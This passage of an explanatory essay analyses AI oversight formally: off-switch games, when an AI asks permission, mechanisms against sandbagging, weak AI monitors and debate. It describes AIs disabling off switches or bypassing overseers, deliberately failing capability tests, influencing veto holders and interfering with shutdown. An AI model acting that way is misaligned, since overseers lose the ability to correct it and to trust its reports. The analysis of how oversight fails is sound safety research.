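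Whether the AI asks depends on how confident it is, even if that confidence is unjustified. Suppose the true probability that its action is good is 0.7, the AI believes it is 0.99, and the overseer errs 3% of the time. The AI will act without asking, which has an expected value of 1, although waiting would have had an expected value of 6.6. Designers could make the AI less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be worse at choosing which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of options. They also point out that the overseer's answer is the AI's only source of information in their game. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

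For an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, they give the gain from waiting over the better of acting and switching off as

*σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the chance that the overseer approves an action worth *U*, *π*′ is how quickly that chance rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the overseer overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain and the overseer is much more likely to approve actions with higher *U*. The second term is what the AI would lose if the overseer overruled it just as often but at random.

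Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and allowed any pattern of human error. They treat an overseer who errs as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The AI's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability *p* that the action is good, its average value *g* when good, its average loss *l* when bad, the chance *r*₊ that the overseer approves a good action, and the chance *r*₋ that they block a bad one. Waiting is worth

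*p r*₊ *g* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₋) *l*

(The theorem as printed has *r*₋ where 1 − *r*₋ belongs, but its proof has the right term.)

Whether the AI gains by asking depends on which kind of error the overseer makes. In the first example, an overseer who approves everything makes waiting worth 1, the same as acting. If the overseer approves every good action but blocks 13.6% of bad ones, the catch rate in the test Willison describes, waiting is worth about 1.8 and the AI should ask. If the overseer blocks every bad action but also refuses nine good ones in ten, waiting is worth only 0.7 and the AI should act without asking. The AI therefore has a reason to ask a careless overseer who would let most of the harm through, but not an overcautious one who would prevent all of it.

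*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who first sends the AI a signal about their preferences. It likewise finds that an AI facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the AI is uncertain.

### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational overseer can give wrong answers for lack of information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI does not, but it has inspected the deletion code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the same to both of them:

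| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks but cannot say which code it has. The user should then refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an average result of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The user would have been wrong about legacy code on both versions, refusing it where it was worth +3 and approving it where it was worth −1. Even though the AI shares the user's goals and the user reasons perfectly, the best policy bypasses the user half the time.

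If the AI could use one word to say which code it had, always asking would again be the best policy, with the maximum possible value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always asking is optimal if the AI can tell the overseer everything it has observed, or if the overseer already knows it. If the AI knows everything the overseer knows, it never needs to ask.

Between those extremes, more information can lead to less asking. In a variant with three operating system versions, the AI should always ask a user who can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the AI should ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The extra digit lets the user give better answers about that kind, but the same answers are often wrong for the other kind, so the AI should run that other kind without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33.

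Letting an AI communicate more can also make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues show that giving the AI one more possible message, when it still has too few to report everything it has seen, can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. The AI uses its few messages for the cases where details matter most to the overseer, and acts without asking in the rest. A one-sentence justification of a complicated action is also a limited message, so adding a justification doesn't necessarily give an AI more reason to ask.

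An overseer can also learn from the fact that the AI asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Grabbing an item at high speed is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound. The operator estimates a 30% chance of a fault, which makes the grab worth +49 on average, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably topple.

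If the robot and the operator both understood a request as a warning, the operator would stop the robot. The robot thinks there is an even chance that the operator has the preferences described above, so the shared understanding is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. But it works only if the robot asks selectively, because an agent that requests permission for every command gives no warning by asking.

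### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem from one decision to a long series. An AI whose training is finished proposes an action at each step, and a control layer chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask". At the same moment, the overseer chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
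| AI plays | The action runs | The action runs |
| AI asks | The action runs | The overseer can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The overseer cannot override an AI that chooses to play, whereas Grigorev could have stopped his agent's command. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the AI's incentive to ask.

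The main theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single function Φ of both players' policies, and when either player alone changes policy, that player's expected payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. Each player's payoff is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

The theorem also needs Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption, which is that the overseer's remainder must not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some situation. This rules out overseers who get a benefit from being asked that Φ does not include.

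Under these two conditions, if the AI gains by switching from ask to play, the overseer does not lose. The AI's gain equals the change in Φ, so Φ has not fallen. By assumption, the overseer's remainder has not fallen either, so their total payoff has not fallen. The same argument covers a series of such switches, as long as each one benefits the AI.

In a single decision with fixed charges for asking and overseeing, the potential condition fails if the AI gets even a small private benefit from acting. If the players start from play and trust, and then the AI switches to ask, the overseer to oversee, the AI back to play and the overseer back to trust, Φ ends where it began. At each switch, the payoff of the player who moves changes, and these four changes must add up to zero. The charges cancel out, and only two of the switches affect the outcome. The overseer's switch to oversee replaces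 or stops the action, and the AI's switch back to play runs it. The changes therefore add up to zero only if the AI and the overseer place exactly the same value on running the action instead of correcting it.

Overman and Bayati mainly meet the conditions by giving both players the same reward, and they acknowledge that this makes the theorem straightforward. They also describe a version with separate rewards, in which the overseer can correct the AI only by shutting it down. There they assume that the overseer values the proposed action at least as much as the AI does, which excludes an AI that is eager to do something harmful.

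Their second theorem uses a shared reward with a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. It assumes that at least one pair of policies never runs an unsafe action, and it applies to the safe pair with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing. Neither player can reduce that total by a change that keeps the system safe. The theorem doesn't cover changes that make the system unsafe, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid them. A large enough penalty for unsafe actions does, provided every unsafe policy has at least some minimum chance of a violation. The designer must also be able to list the unsafe actions in every situation, which for a coding agent would be most of the problem.

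Overman and Bayati also cover players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is within *κ* of a shared reward at every step, the overseer can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) from a change in play that benefits the AI, where *γ* is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. This limit can be large, reaching 50 when *γ* is 0.99 and *κ* is 0.125.

### Lava and smart locks

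Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an AI to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava across the paths in three places, all on the AI's usual route. When the AI asked and the overseer intervened, the system picked a random move that did not enter the lava, so the overseer could recognize danger but did not know the way to the goal. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

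Both players learned by trial and error, each adjusting only its own policy. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%. In a second version, the AI received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the overseer a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. The AI asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer chose to oversee on about 32%, again with no violations. This is far better than the theory guarantees. For differences of that size, the bound allows a loss of 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

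The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of assistants using tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the AI to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party that starts at 8 PM. The request doesn't make clear which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of safe and risky steps. Overman and Bayati then fine-tuned two copies of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters, one to choose whether to play or ask, and the other to choose whether to trust or oversee. They trained the copies on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

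Averages over ten training runs were:

| | AI asks | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

When training began, both rates were already about 85% at risky steps and 40–50% at safe ones, so much of what the models learned was to stop interrupting needlessly. This is useful because in the smart-lock scenario, asking only at the two risky steps scores about +21, while asking at every step scores about −18 and never asking scores −32.

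The experiment provides no evidence about human judgment, because the "human" was also a language model and oversight always worked. Whenever the AI asked and the overseer chose to oversee, the simulation moved to a safe outcome. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* warns of approval fatigue, but the game represents it only as a fixed charge for each request. The thousandth answer is as good as the first. (A later section covers how often real overseers make mistakes.)

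### An AI with goals of its own

All these results assume that the AI has nearly the same payoffs as the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no inherent conflict with the party it works for. In their view, misalignment arises because designers cannot specify the right reward for every situation. This reasonably describes what designers are trying to build, but it doesn't show that training produces an AI that treats its overseer's judgment as evidence about its own goals.

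An AI can have somewhat different goals from the overseer and still gain by asking, provided it agrees with the overseer about which actions would be disasters. Suppose the AI in the first example gets a private benefit *k* whenever the action runs, and the overseer judges perfectly. Acting is then worth 1 + *k* to the AI and waiting is worth 7 + 0.7*k*, so waiting is better as long as *k* is below 20. Above 20, the AI wants the action even when it harms the overseer by 20.

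Above that point the result reverses, and the more reliably the overseer blocks harmful actions, the more the AI gains by avoiding the overseer. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this is true of almost any goal an AI regards as settled, if the AI sees no value in having its errors corrected. Such an AI could avoid a veto without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who hold the veto. Clark thinks even a sincere concern for human welfare might not prevent this, because the people who hold the veto are a tiny share of everyone whose welfare counts. Clark accepts the off-switch result for an AI that is truly uncertain about its goal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar incentive in a model of a misaligned AI, which gains by removing the risk of shutdown if it gives enough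 weight to the future.

Current systems show some evidence of such behavior. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. An AI with ordinary goals can do this if it treats the assigned task as settled and a shutdown as an obstacle, rather than as information about what the user wants.

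If an AI has its own goals, the overseer can still make it ask by controlling what it can do. A server that rejects any command without a human's approval works whatever the AI wants, as long as the AI can't get around it. The Oversight Game has no such control. With one, the AI would have to ask, but it would gain by making a harmful action look good, and the overseer would be back in the position of someone listening to a biased adviser.

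A penalty for acting without permission could also work. In the example with a private benefit, the expected penalty has to exceed 0.3*k* − 6. This threshold is 1.5 if *k* is 25 and 24 if *k* is 100. An overseer who doesn't know *k* can't tell how large the penalty has to be. Anyone designing rewards for an AI whose aims are unknown faces this problem.

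## Designing rewards and permissions for an AI whose aims are unknown

An overseer who does not know an AI's aims can still try to write rules that suit every kind of AI they might face. Bergemann and colleagues work out when rewards and permissions can do this.

### Lying and then disobeying

In this model, an AI's type is everything the designer does not know about it: what it wants, which actions it can carry out, what it believes, and how much it will learn about the situation before it acts. The AI reports a type, and the mechanism returns an instruction and sets a reward for each possible action. The AI then learns more about the situation and acts. A reward of minus infinity represents a blocked action, so permissions are a special case of rewards. A report can be anything the designer sees beforehand and reacts to, such as a test score, a track record or an action submitted for approval.

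An AI can hide an ability but not fake one, so a type can pass only for types that are no more capable than itself. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, had studied agents like this, whose true characteristics limit which lies they can tell. For an AI of type *t*, every type *t*′ that it can pass for, and every way *d* of choosing its actions, the rules must satisfy

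E[*u*ₜ(*a*) + *r*(*t*, *a*)] ≥ E[*u*ₜ(*d*) + *r*(*t*′, *d*)]

Here *a* is the action the mechanism recommends after an honest report, *u*ₜ is what an action is worth to the AI itself, and *r* is the reward, which depends on the report and the action. The left side is what the AI gets from reporting honestly and obeying, and the right side is what it gets from lying and then taking whatever action suits it.

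Rewards and permissions must ensure that an AI cannot gain by combining lying with disobedience, even if it gains nothing from either alone. Suppose a coding agent may be weak, able only to edit files, or strong, able to change live servers too. The operator wants it only to edit files, and blocks server commands only if it tests as strong. A strong agent gains nothing by disobeying after an honest test, because the commands are blocked. It also gains nothing by faking weakness and then only editing files. But it does gain if it fakes weakness and then changes the servers. The operator can prevent this by blocking the commands whatever the test result, which makes no difference to an agent that is really weak.

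Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If some set of rules can produce an outcome, the designer can produce the same outcome with rules under which the AI honestly reports its type and obeys the designer's recommendation. To write these new rules, the designer works out how each type would respond to the original ones. The designer then asks the AI for its type and recommends that type's response.

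The principle can fail if an AI can fake only results close to its true level. Suppose type A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, but A cannot pass for C. The designer wants to give access to B and C but not to A. If the designer admits any AI that tests as B or C, A will get in by passing for B. Admitting only AIs that test as C keeps A out, but B then has to lie to get in. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that once the principle fails, finding the best rules is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even with only two outcomes and types that all want the same thing. Bergemann and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that an AI that can pass for B can also pass for anything B can.

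### Failing a test on purpose

Their main application is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test to get better treatment. It can be worked through with the earlier server example, in which the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million and the overseer's loss is the squared error. The AI now places the order itself, and the overseer can only cap what it spends. Measured in millions of dollars, the best cap for an AI with a known bias *b* of up to 0.5 is 1 − *b*. This cap binds whenever the right amount is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and it is the midpoint of that range.

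Suppose the overseer has one of two AIs, with equal probability. The weaker one can manage at most $0.8 million of servers and the stronger one $1 million. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.4.

If the stronger AI has the smaller bias, the overseer would like to cap it at $0.9 million and the weaker one at $0.6 million. A capability test makes this possible because the weaker AI cannot pass it, and the stronger AI would only lower its own cap by deliberately failing.

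If the stronger AI has the larger bias, the overseer would like to cap it at $0.6 million and let the weaker one spend up to its limit of $0.8 million. But the stronger AI would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. To prevent this, the cap for failing must be no higher than the cap for passing. The best rule of this kind is a single cap of about $0.71 million, so the test is useless. The overseer's expected losses are:

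| | Stronger AI less biased | Stronger AI more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows which AI it is | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Best rule using the test | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| One cap, no test | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Overseer trusts the test and the AI games it | 0.042 | 0.049 |

In the second column, the overseer does worse by trusting the test than by having no test. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, tests work as well as knowing each AI's type. If bias rises with capability, a single cap for all AIs works as well as testing them. If AIs of middling capability are the most biased, the best rule sets the same cap for a range of them and a looser cap for AIs that prove they are more capable.

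The negative result assumes that the overseer can offer only permissions. Since only the stronger AI can pass the test, the overseer could attach a bonus to passing. A cap of $0.6 million instead of $0.8 million raises the stronger AI's loss by about 0.1, so it would pass honestly for any bonus worth more than that. This follows from the general conditions in the same paper, because the weaker AI cannot claim the bonus. During training, a bonus is just a higher reward, but it is less clear what an overseer could offer a deployed AI.

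The overseer also has to know whether more capable AIs are more or less biased, which may be the hardest to find out. If all types are equally capable, tests cannot tell them apart, and one cap is again best as long as no bias is too large. The best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), where *m* is the average bias and *v* is its variance. An AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 gets the same cap as one with a known bias of 0.29. Bergemann and colleagues use *v* to measure how poorly the designer understands the AI. They find that reducing *v* helps more when the AI is better aligned on average, because a better-aligned AI has a looser cap, which gives it more freedom to misuse.

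### A weaker AI as monitor

An overseer may leave approval to another AI, as users of Claude Code's automatic mode do. Bergemann and colleagues model a weak monitor that cannot judge the right amount to spend but can see the stronger AI's bias exactly, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor may have a bias of its own. They compare three powers it could have:

- It can permit the AI to spend what it likes, or block it, in which case spending is fixed at $0.5 million.
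- It can choose the set of amounts that the AI may spend.
- It can choose how much reward the AI gets for each amount.

With a monitor whose own bias is 0.1, their formulas give these losses for the human:

| | AI has no bias | AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or block | 0 | 0.09 |
| Set of permitted amounts | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The human would want the monitor to block the biased AI, since the loss from blocking is only 0.083. But the monitor permits it, because the monitor itself wants a third of the overspending. A monitor that instead controls the rewards makes every AI overspend by 0.1, including one that would otherwise have spent the right amount. The best power to give the monitor therefore depends on how likely the AI is to be biased. Permit-or-block is best up to a probability of about 9%, a set of permitted amounts is best from there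 to about 12%, and a reward schedule is best above that.

A person approving an agent's commands also has only the power to permit or block. That power is crude even for an unbiased monitor, which would block the biased AI and incur a loss of 0.083. If the same monitor controlled the rewards, it could reduce the loss to zero.

The human can even get a loss of zero from a biased monitor by limiting which reward schedules it may choose. The monitor reports the AI's bias as some number *b*′, and the AI then gets a reward of −2*b*′*a* for spending *a*. If its true bias is *b* and the right amount is *θ*, its payoff is

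−(*a* − *θ* − *b*)² − 2*b*′*a* = −(*a* − *θ* − (*b* − *b*′))² + terms that do not depend on *a*

so it behaves as if its bias were *b* − *b*′, which is zero if the monitor reported accurately. Each schedule also permits two absurd amounts, one far too high and one far too low (a negative amount, which the mathematics allows but a real budget does not). Their rewards are set so that the AI chooses one of them only if its remaining bias makes it want to spend more than $1 million or less than nothing. After an accurate report, that never happens.

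Suppose the monitor wants to overspend by $0.1 million and the high amount is $1.8 million. If the monitor understates the AI's bias by $0.1 million, it gets exactly what it wants 90% of the time. In the other 10%, when the right amount is above $0.9 million, the AI spends $1.8 million. The monitor's expected loss is 0.056 if it understates the bias and 0.01 if it reports accurately, so it reports accurately. The human needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If that limit is $0.1 million, any high amount above about $1.56 million is enough to make the monitor report accurately.

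This construction is robust to a monitor with the wrong aims but not to one that makes mistakes. Like any safety system that works by leaving a disastrous option open, it needs a very accurate monitor. If the monitor accidentally reports a bias 0.05 too low, the AI spends $1.8 million one time in twenty, and the human's loss is about 0.036. If the monitor were free to choose any schedule, the same mistake would cause a loss of about 0.023.

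### What the designer must observe and promise

These caps and schedules don't require anyone to find out how much the AI should have spent, but they all require the overseer to observe exactly how much it spends. Grigorev could see the command `terraform destroy` but not which resources it would delete, so a reward or penalty based on the command alone could not have distinguished a harmless use from a disastrous one.

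The general theory also allows rewards that depend on the true situation. A designer who can measure both the action and the situation exactly can set a reward for every combination and get the best possible outcome. For many consequential decisions, this requires someone to learn the true situation while the reward still matters to the AI. If the designer can measure neither the action nor the situation, rewards are useless.

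If nobody will learn the truth, the designer can score one AI's report against another's. Bergemann and colleagues show that this can produce any outcome the AIs are capable of, provided that different types have different beliefs about the other AI, the designer knows what each type believes, and rewards can be as large as necessary. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium but don't rule out others, and they leave collusion to future work.

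The AI must also respond to rewards as the model assumes, by weighing them against whatever else it wants. Bergemann and colleagues don't claim that AI systems literally have preferences. It is enough for them that a system's choices are coherent enough to look like the pursuit of some goal. They add that selection could produce strategic behavior in a system that understands nothing about its situation. If developers retrain models that they catch misbehaving, the models that misbehave only when oversight is weak will survive. (A later section covers the evidence on whether training makes models seek reward.)

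Permissions require fewer assumptions about the AI than rewards do, since a cap that the AI cannot get around works whatever the AI wants. If the overseer in the server example allows any amount from $0 to $0.71 million, their expected loss cannot exceed about 0.42, even if the AI knows the right amount and always picks the worst one allowed. This worst-case guarantee is weak, since always spending $0.5 million without any AI has an expected loss of only 0.083. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a similar case, in which the AI wants either to help the designer or to hurt them. The designer tries to limit the damage by controlling what the AI knows and what it may decide, rather than by testing whether it is hostile.

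The overseer must also keep their promises. Suppose the stronger AI is the more biased one, and the overseer promises a cap of $0.71 million whatever the test shows. The AI then has no reason to fail on purpose. But once it has passed, the overseer would rather cut its cap to $0.6 million, and an AI that expects this will fail the test. The promise is much easier to keep when the stronger AI is less biased, because the overseer would choose the promised caps anyway after seeing the results. AI companies' published policies on testing and deployment are such promises, and the companies can revise them.

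*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to repeated interactions, in which the prospect of more autonomy later can give an AI a reason to behave well now. An AI can still combine a false report with later actions that exploit it, so the rules must deter that combination at every stage. The designer also has to commit to more, because they must fix in advance how every possible history will affect the AI's future permissions.

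### Cases that no reward anticipates

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer can list every action the AI might take. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a complete list of rewards is as unrealistic for an AI as a complete contract is for an employee. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts leave gaps because people cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Designers of reward functions have similar problems.

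Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward covers only the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human employee with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add terms that the contract leaves out. The employee might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers could simply write these norms into an AI, since the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against those actions.

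The economics of incomplete contracts also suggests steps a designer can take in the meantime, such as weakening the incentives on whatever is easy to measure. An agent with a large reward for passing software tests will neglect security if nobody measures it, so a smaller reward may give a better overall result. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea, which comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, to AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards.

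Another way to handle gaps in a contract is to give somebody the right to decide whatever it leaves open. Human approval is a right of this kind, which is probably the best argument for it here. An overseer who sees the vase can stop the robot even if nobody thought of vases when designing its reward. This works only if the overseer notices that the case is unusual and the robot's plan mentions the vase. The alternative is to trust the AI's judgment in every gap, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal whose values differ from the AI's should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned.

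Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could be a signal of its alignment, if being corrected is worse for a misaligned AI. Suppose asking gets an AI future permissions that it values at 5, and the expected loss from being corrected is 1 for an aligned AI and 10 for a misaligned one. Then only the aligned AI will ask. But a misaligned AI that is patiently trying to gain power might value those permissions at 20 and ask too, so the signal is least reliable for this kind of AI.

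A designer who later discovers a gap can also change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a strategic AI may have reason to withhold information to keep its original reward, so people might need to "buy out" the AI by making the change worth its while.

### The overseer's own incentive to check

Overseers are usually employees, with incentives of their own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task without AI, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task.

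In their illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. Handing it to the AI unchecked saves the worker that effort and lowers their expected benefit by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, so they gain 1.1. The employer's expected benefit falls by 0.1 × 26 = 2.6, while their share of the saved effort is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so they lose 1.85. The worker gains from delegating because they have less at stake than the employer, not because they are lazy or mistaken about the AI.

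The worker checks only if they are good enough at it. An effort of *s* takes *s* points from the worker and catches an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* is the worker's skill at checking. Catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 points, and the AI makes one 35% of the time, so checking brings the worker 2.8 points times the chance of catching an error. A worker with *α* below about 0.18 doesn't check at all, because even the first bit of effort would lose more points than it gains. With *α* at 0.5, the worker puts in 0.67 points of effort and catches 40% of errors, which leaves the employer slightly better off than if the worker had done the task by hand.

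Small differences in skill can lead to sudden changes in behavior. A faster worker, who needs only 1.25 points of effort to do the task by hand, does it by hand if *α* is just below 0.25. Just above 0.25, the same worker gives every task to the AI and catches only 22% of its errors, and the employer loses about 0.95 points per task. A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker has an *α* of 0.1 and needs 1 point of effort to do the task by hand. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker switches from doing the task to approving the AI's work unchecked, and the employer loses 1 point.

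Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate these quantities from data on clinicians reading medical images. In a set of 38 cases, one clinician got every finding right in 44.7% when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and the model implies that they caught only about 9% of its errors. This example demonstrates the method on one person and does not test the theory.

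In the model, the AI's errors are accidents, so the rates at which the overseer catches them do not apply to an AI that picks the harmful proposals the overseer is worst at judging.

An employer can respond by rewarding checking directly. For a worker with an *α* of 0.1 who needs 2.5 points of effort to do the task by hand, the first bit of checking brings in 0.56 points per point of effort, so the employer must add at least 0.44 per point. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to check, but they assume that the employer can observe the effort. If the employer sees only how long a request stayed open or whether the worker ticked a box, the reward will produce long waits and ticked boxes rather than checking. Designers have the same measurement problem with the AI.

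## Proof by debate between two AI systems

In a debate, one AI, the proposer, defends an action, and another, the critic, earns a reward for exposing an error in the defense. The overseer then has to decide only whether the error is real, which is often much easier than finding it. If the overseer can do this, they don't need to observe how hard the critic checks, just as an employer can pay an inspector for the flaws they find rather than for their effort.

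Grigorev approved the destroy command because he did not think to ask what the state file listed. A critic that could read the file might have pointed to the line naming the live database, and Grigorev would have needed to check only that line. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example in which the proposer has written a large change to a program. The critic objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a single call to a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production servers run a different version of the library. The overseer can settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without having to understand the program.

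The theory of debate assumes that the overseer will answer a small question like this correctly whenever asked, though each answer takes time. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle, so the overseer here is the human-judgment oracle. This assumption makes proofs possible because "true" can then mean whatever would follow if the overseer had time to answer every relevant question. The theorems therefore offer no protection when the overseer's answers are wrong.

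### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A person then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend a false one.

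"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might have felt sure about Bali until hearing the passport objection, so the debate stops only when one side has nothing more to say that would change the verdict. The debate also follows a single line of argument, while a full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices and weather. But if both debaters choose their best arguments, the line they follow is evidence about all the others.

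All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their own experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. It saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which ones. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. (A later section covers debates before human judges.)

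The debate game is mainly a training method. After training, Irving and colleagues would skip the debate and use the AI's opening answer, on the theory that the AI has learned to give answers it could defend. An overseer who wants protection on each action a deployed agent proposes would have to keep running the debates.

### What the equivalence with PSPACE means

To measure what debate can do in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast algorithm *H*, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI supplies solutions and *H* checks them, the range widens to the class NP. With a critic as well, and *n* statements from each side, the proposer can win on question *q* exactly when

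∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … ∃*x*ₙ ∀*y*ₙ : *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) = 1

In words, the proposer has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, for any reply *y*₁, it has a second statement *x*₂, and so on until *H* accepts. If *n* can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

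Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a huge calculation. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose the proposer claims 173 and, when asked to split the total, says that 97 of them are below 512. The count of 97 is correct, so the error is in the upper half, where the proposer's claim implies 76 primes but there are only 75. The critic picks the upper half, the proposer splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take about 100 rounds.

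The critic's job is much harder because it must know which half contains the error. For numbers of that size, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. The theorem leaves this difficulty out by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that the overseer's limited ability need not be what limits debate.

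The theorem also assumes a judge that suits the problem and makes no errors. People tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe, and a debate follows only one line of argument, so the critic may have no chance to correct a false premise. The theorem doesn't show that training will lead to perfect play, either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both AIs become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

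The debaters also have to be well matched, since a much stronger proposer might tell lies that the critic cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model solves this but makes collusion more of a concern. The main protection against collusion is that only one side can win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

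If the debaters are all-powerful, the overseer needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the proposer writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation and the critic then points to one gate. The overseer reads the critic's pointer, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, that is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. The paper also proves that if the answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, the overseer has to read at least log₂ *n* bits.

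### Flaws that neither side can find

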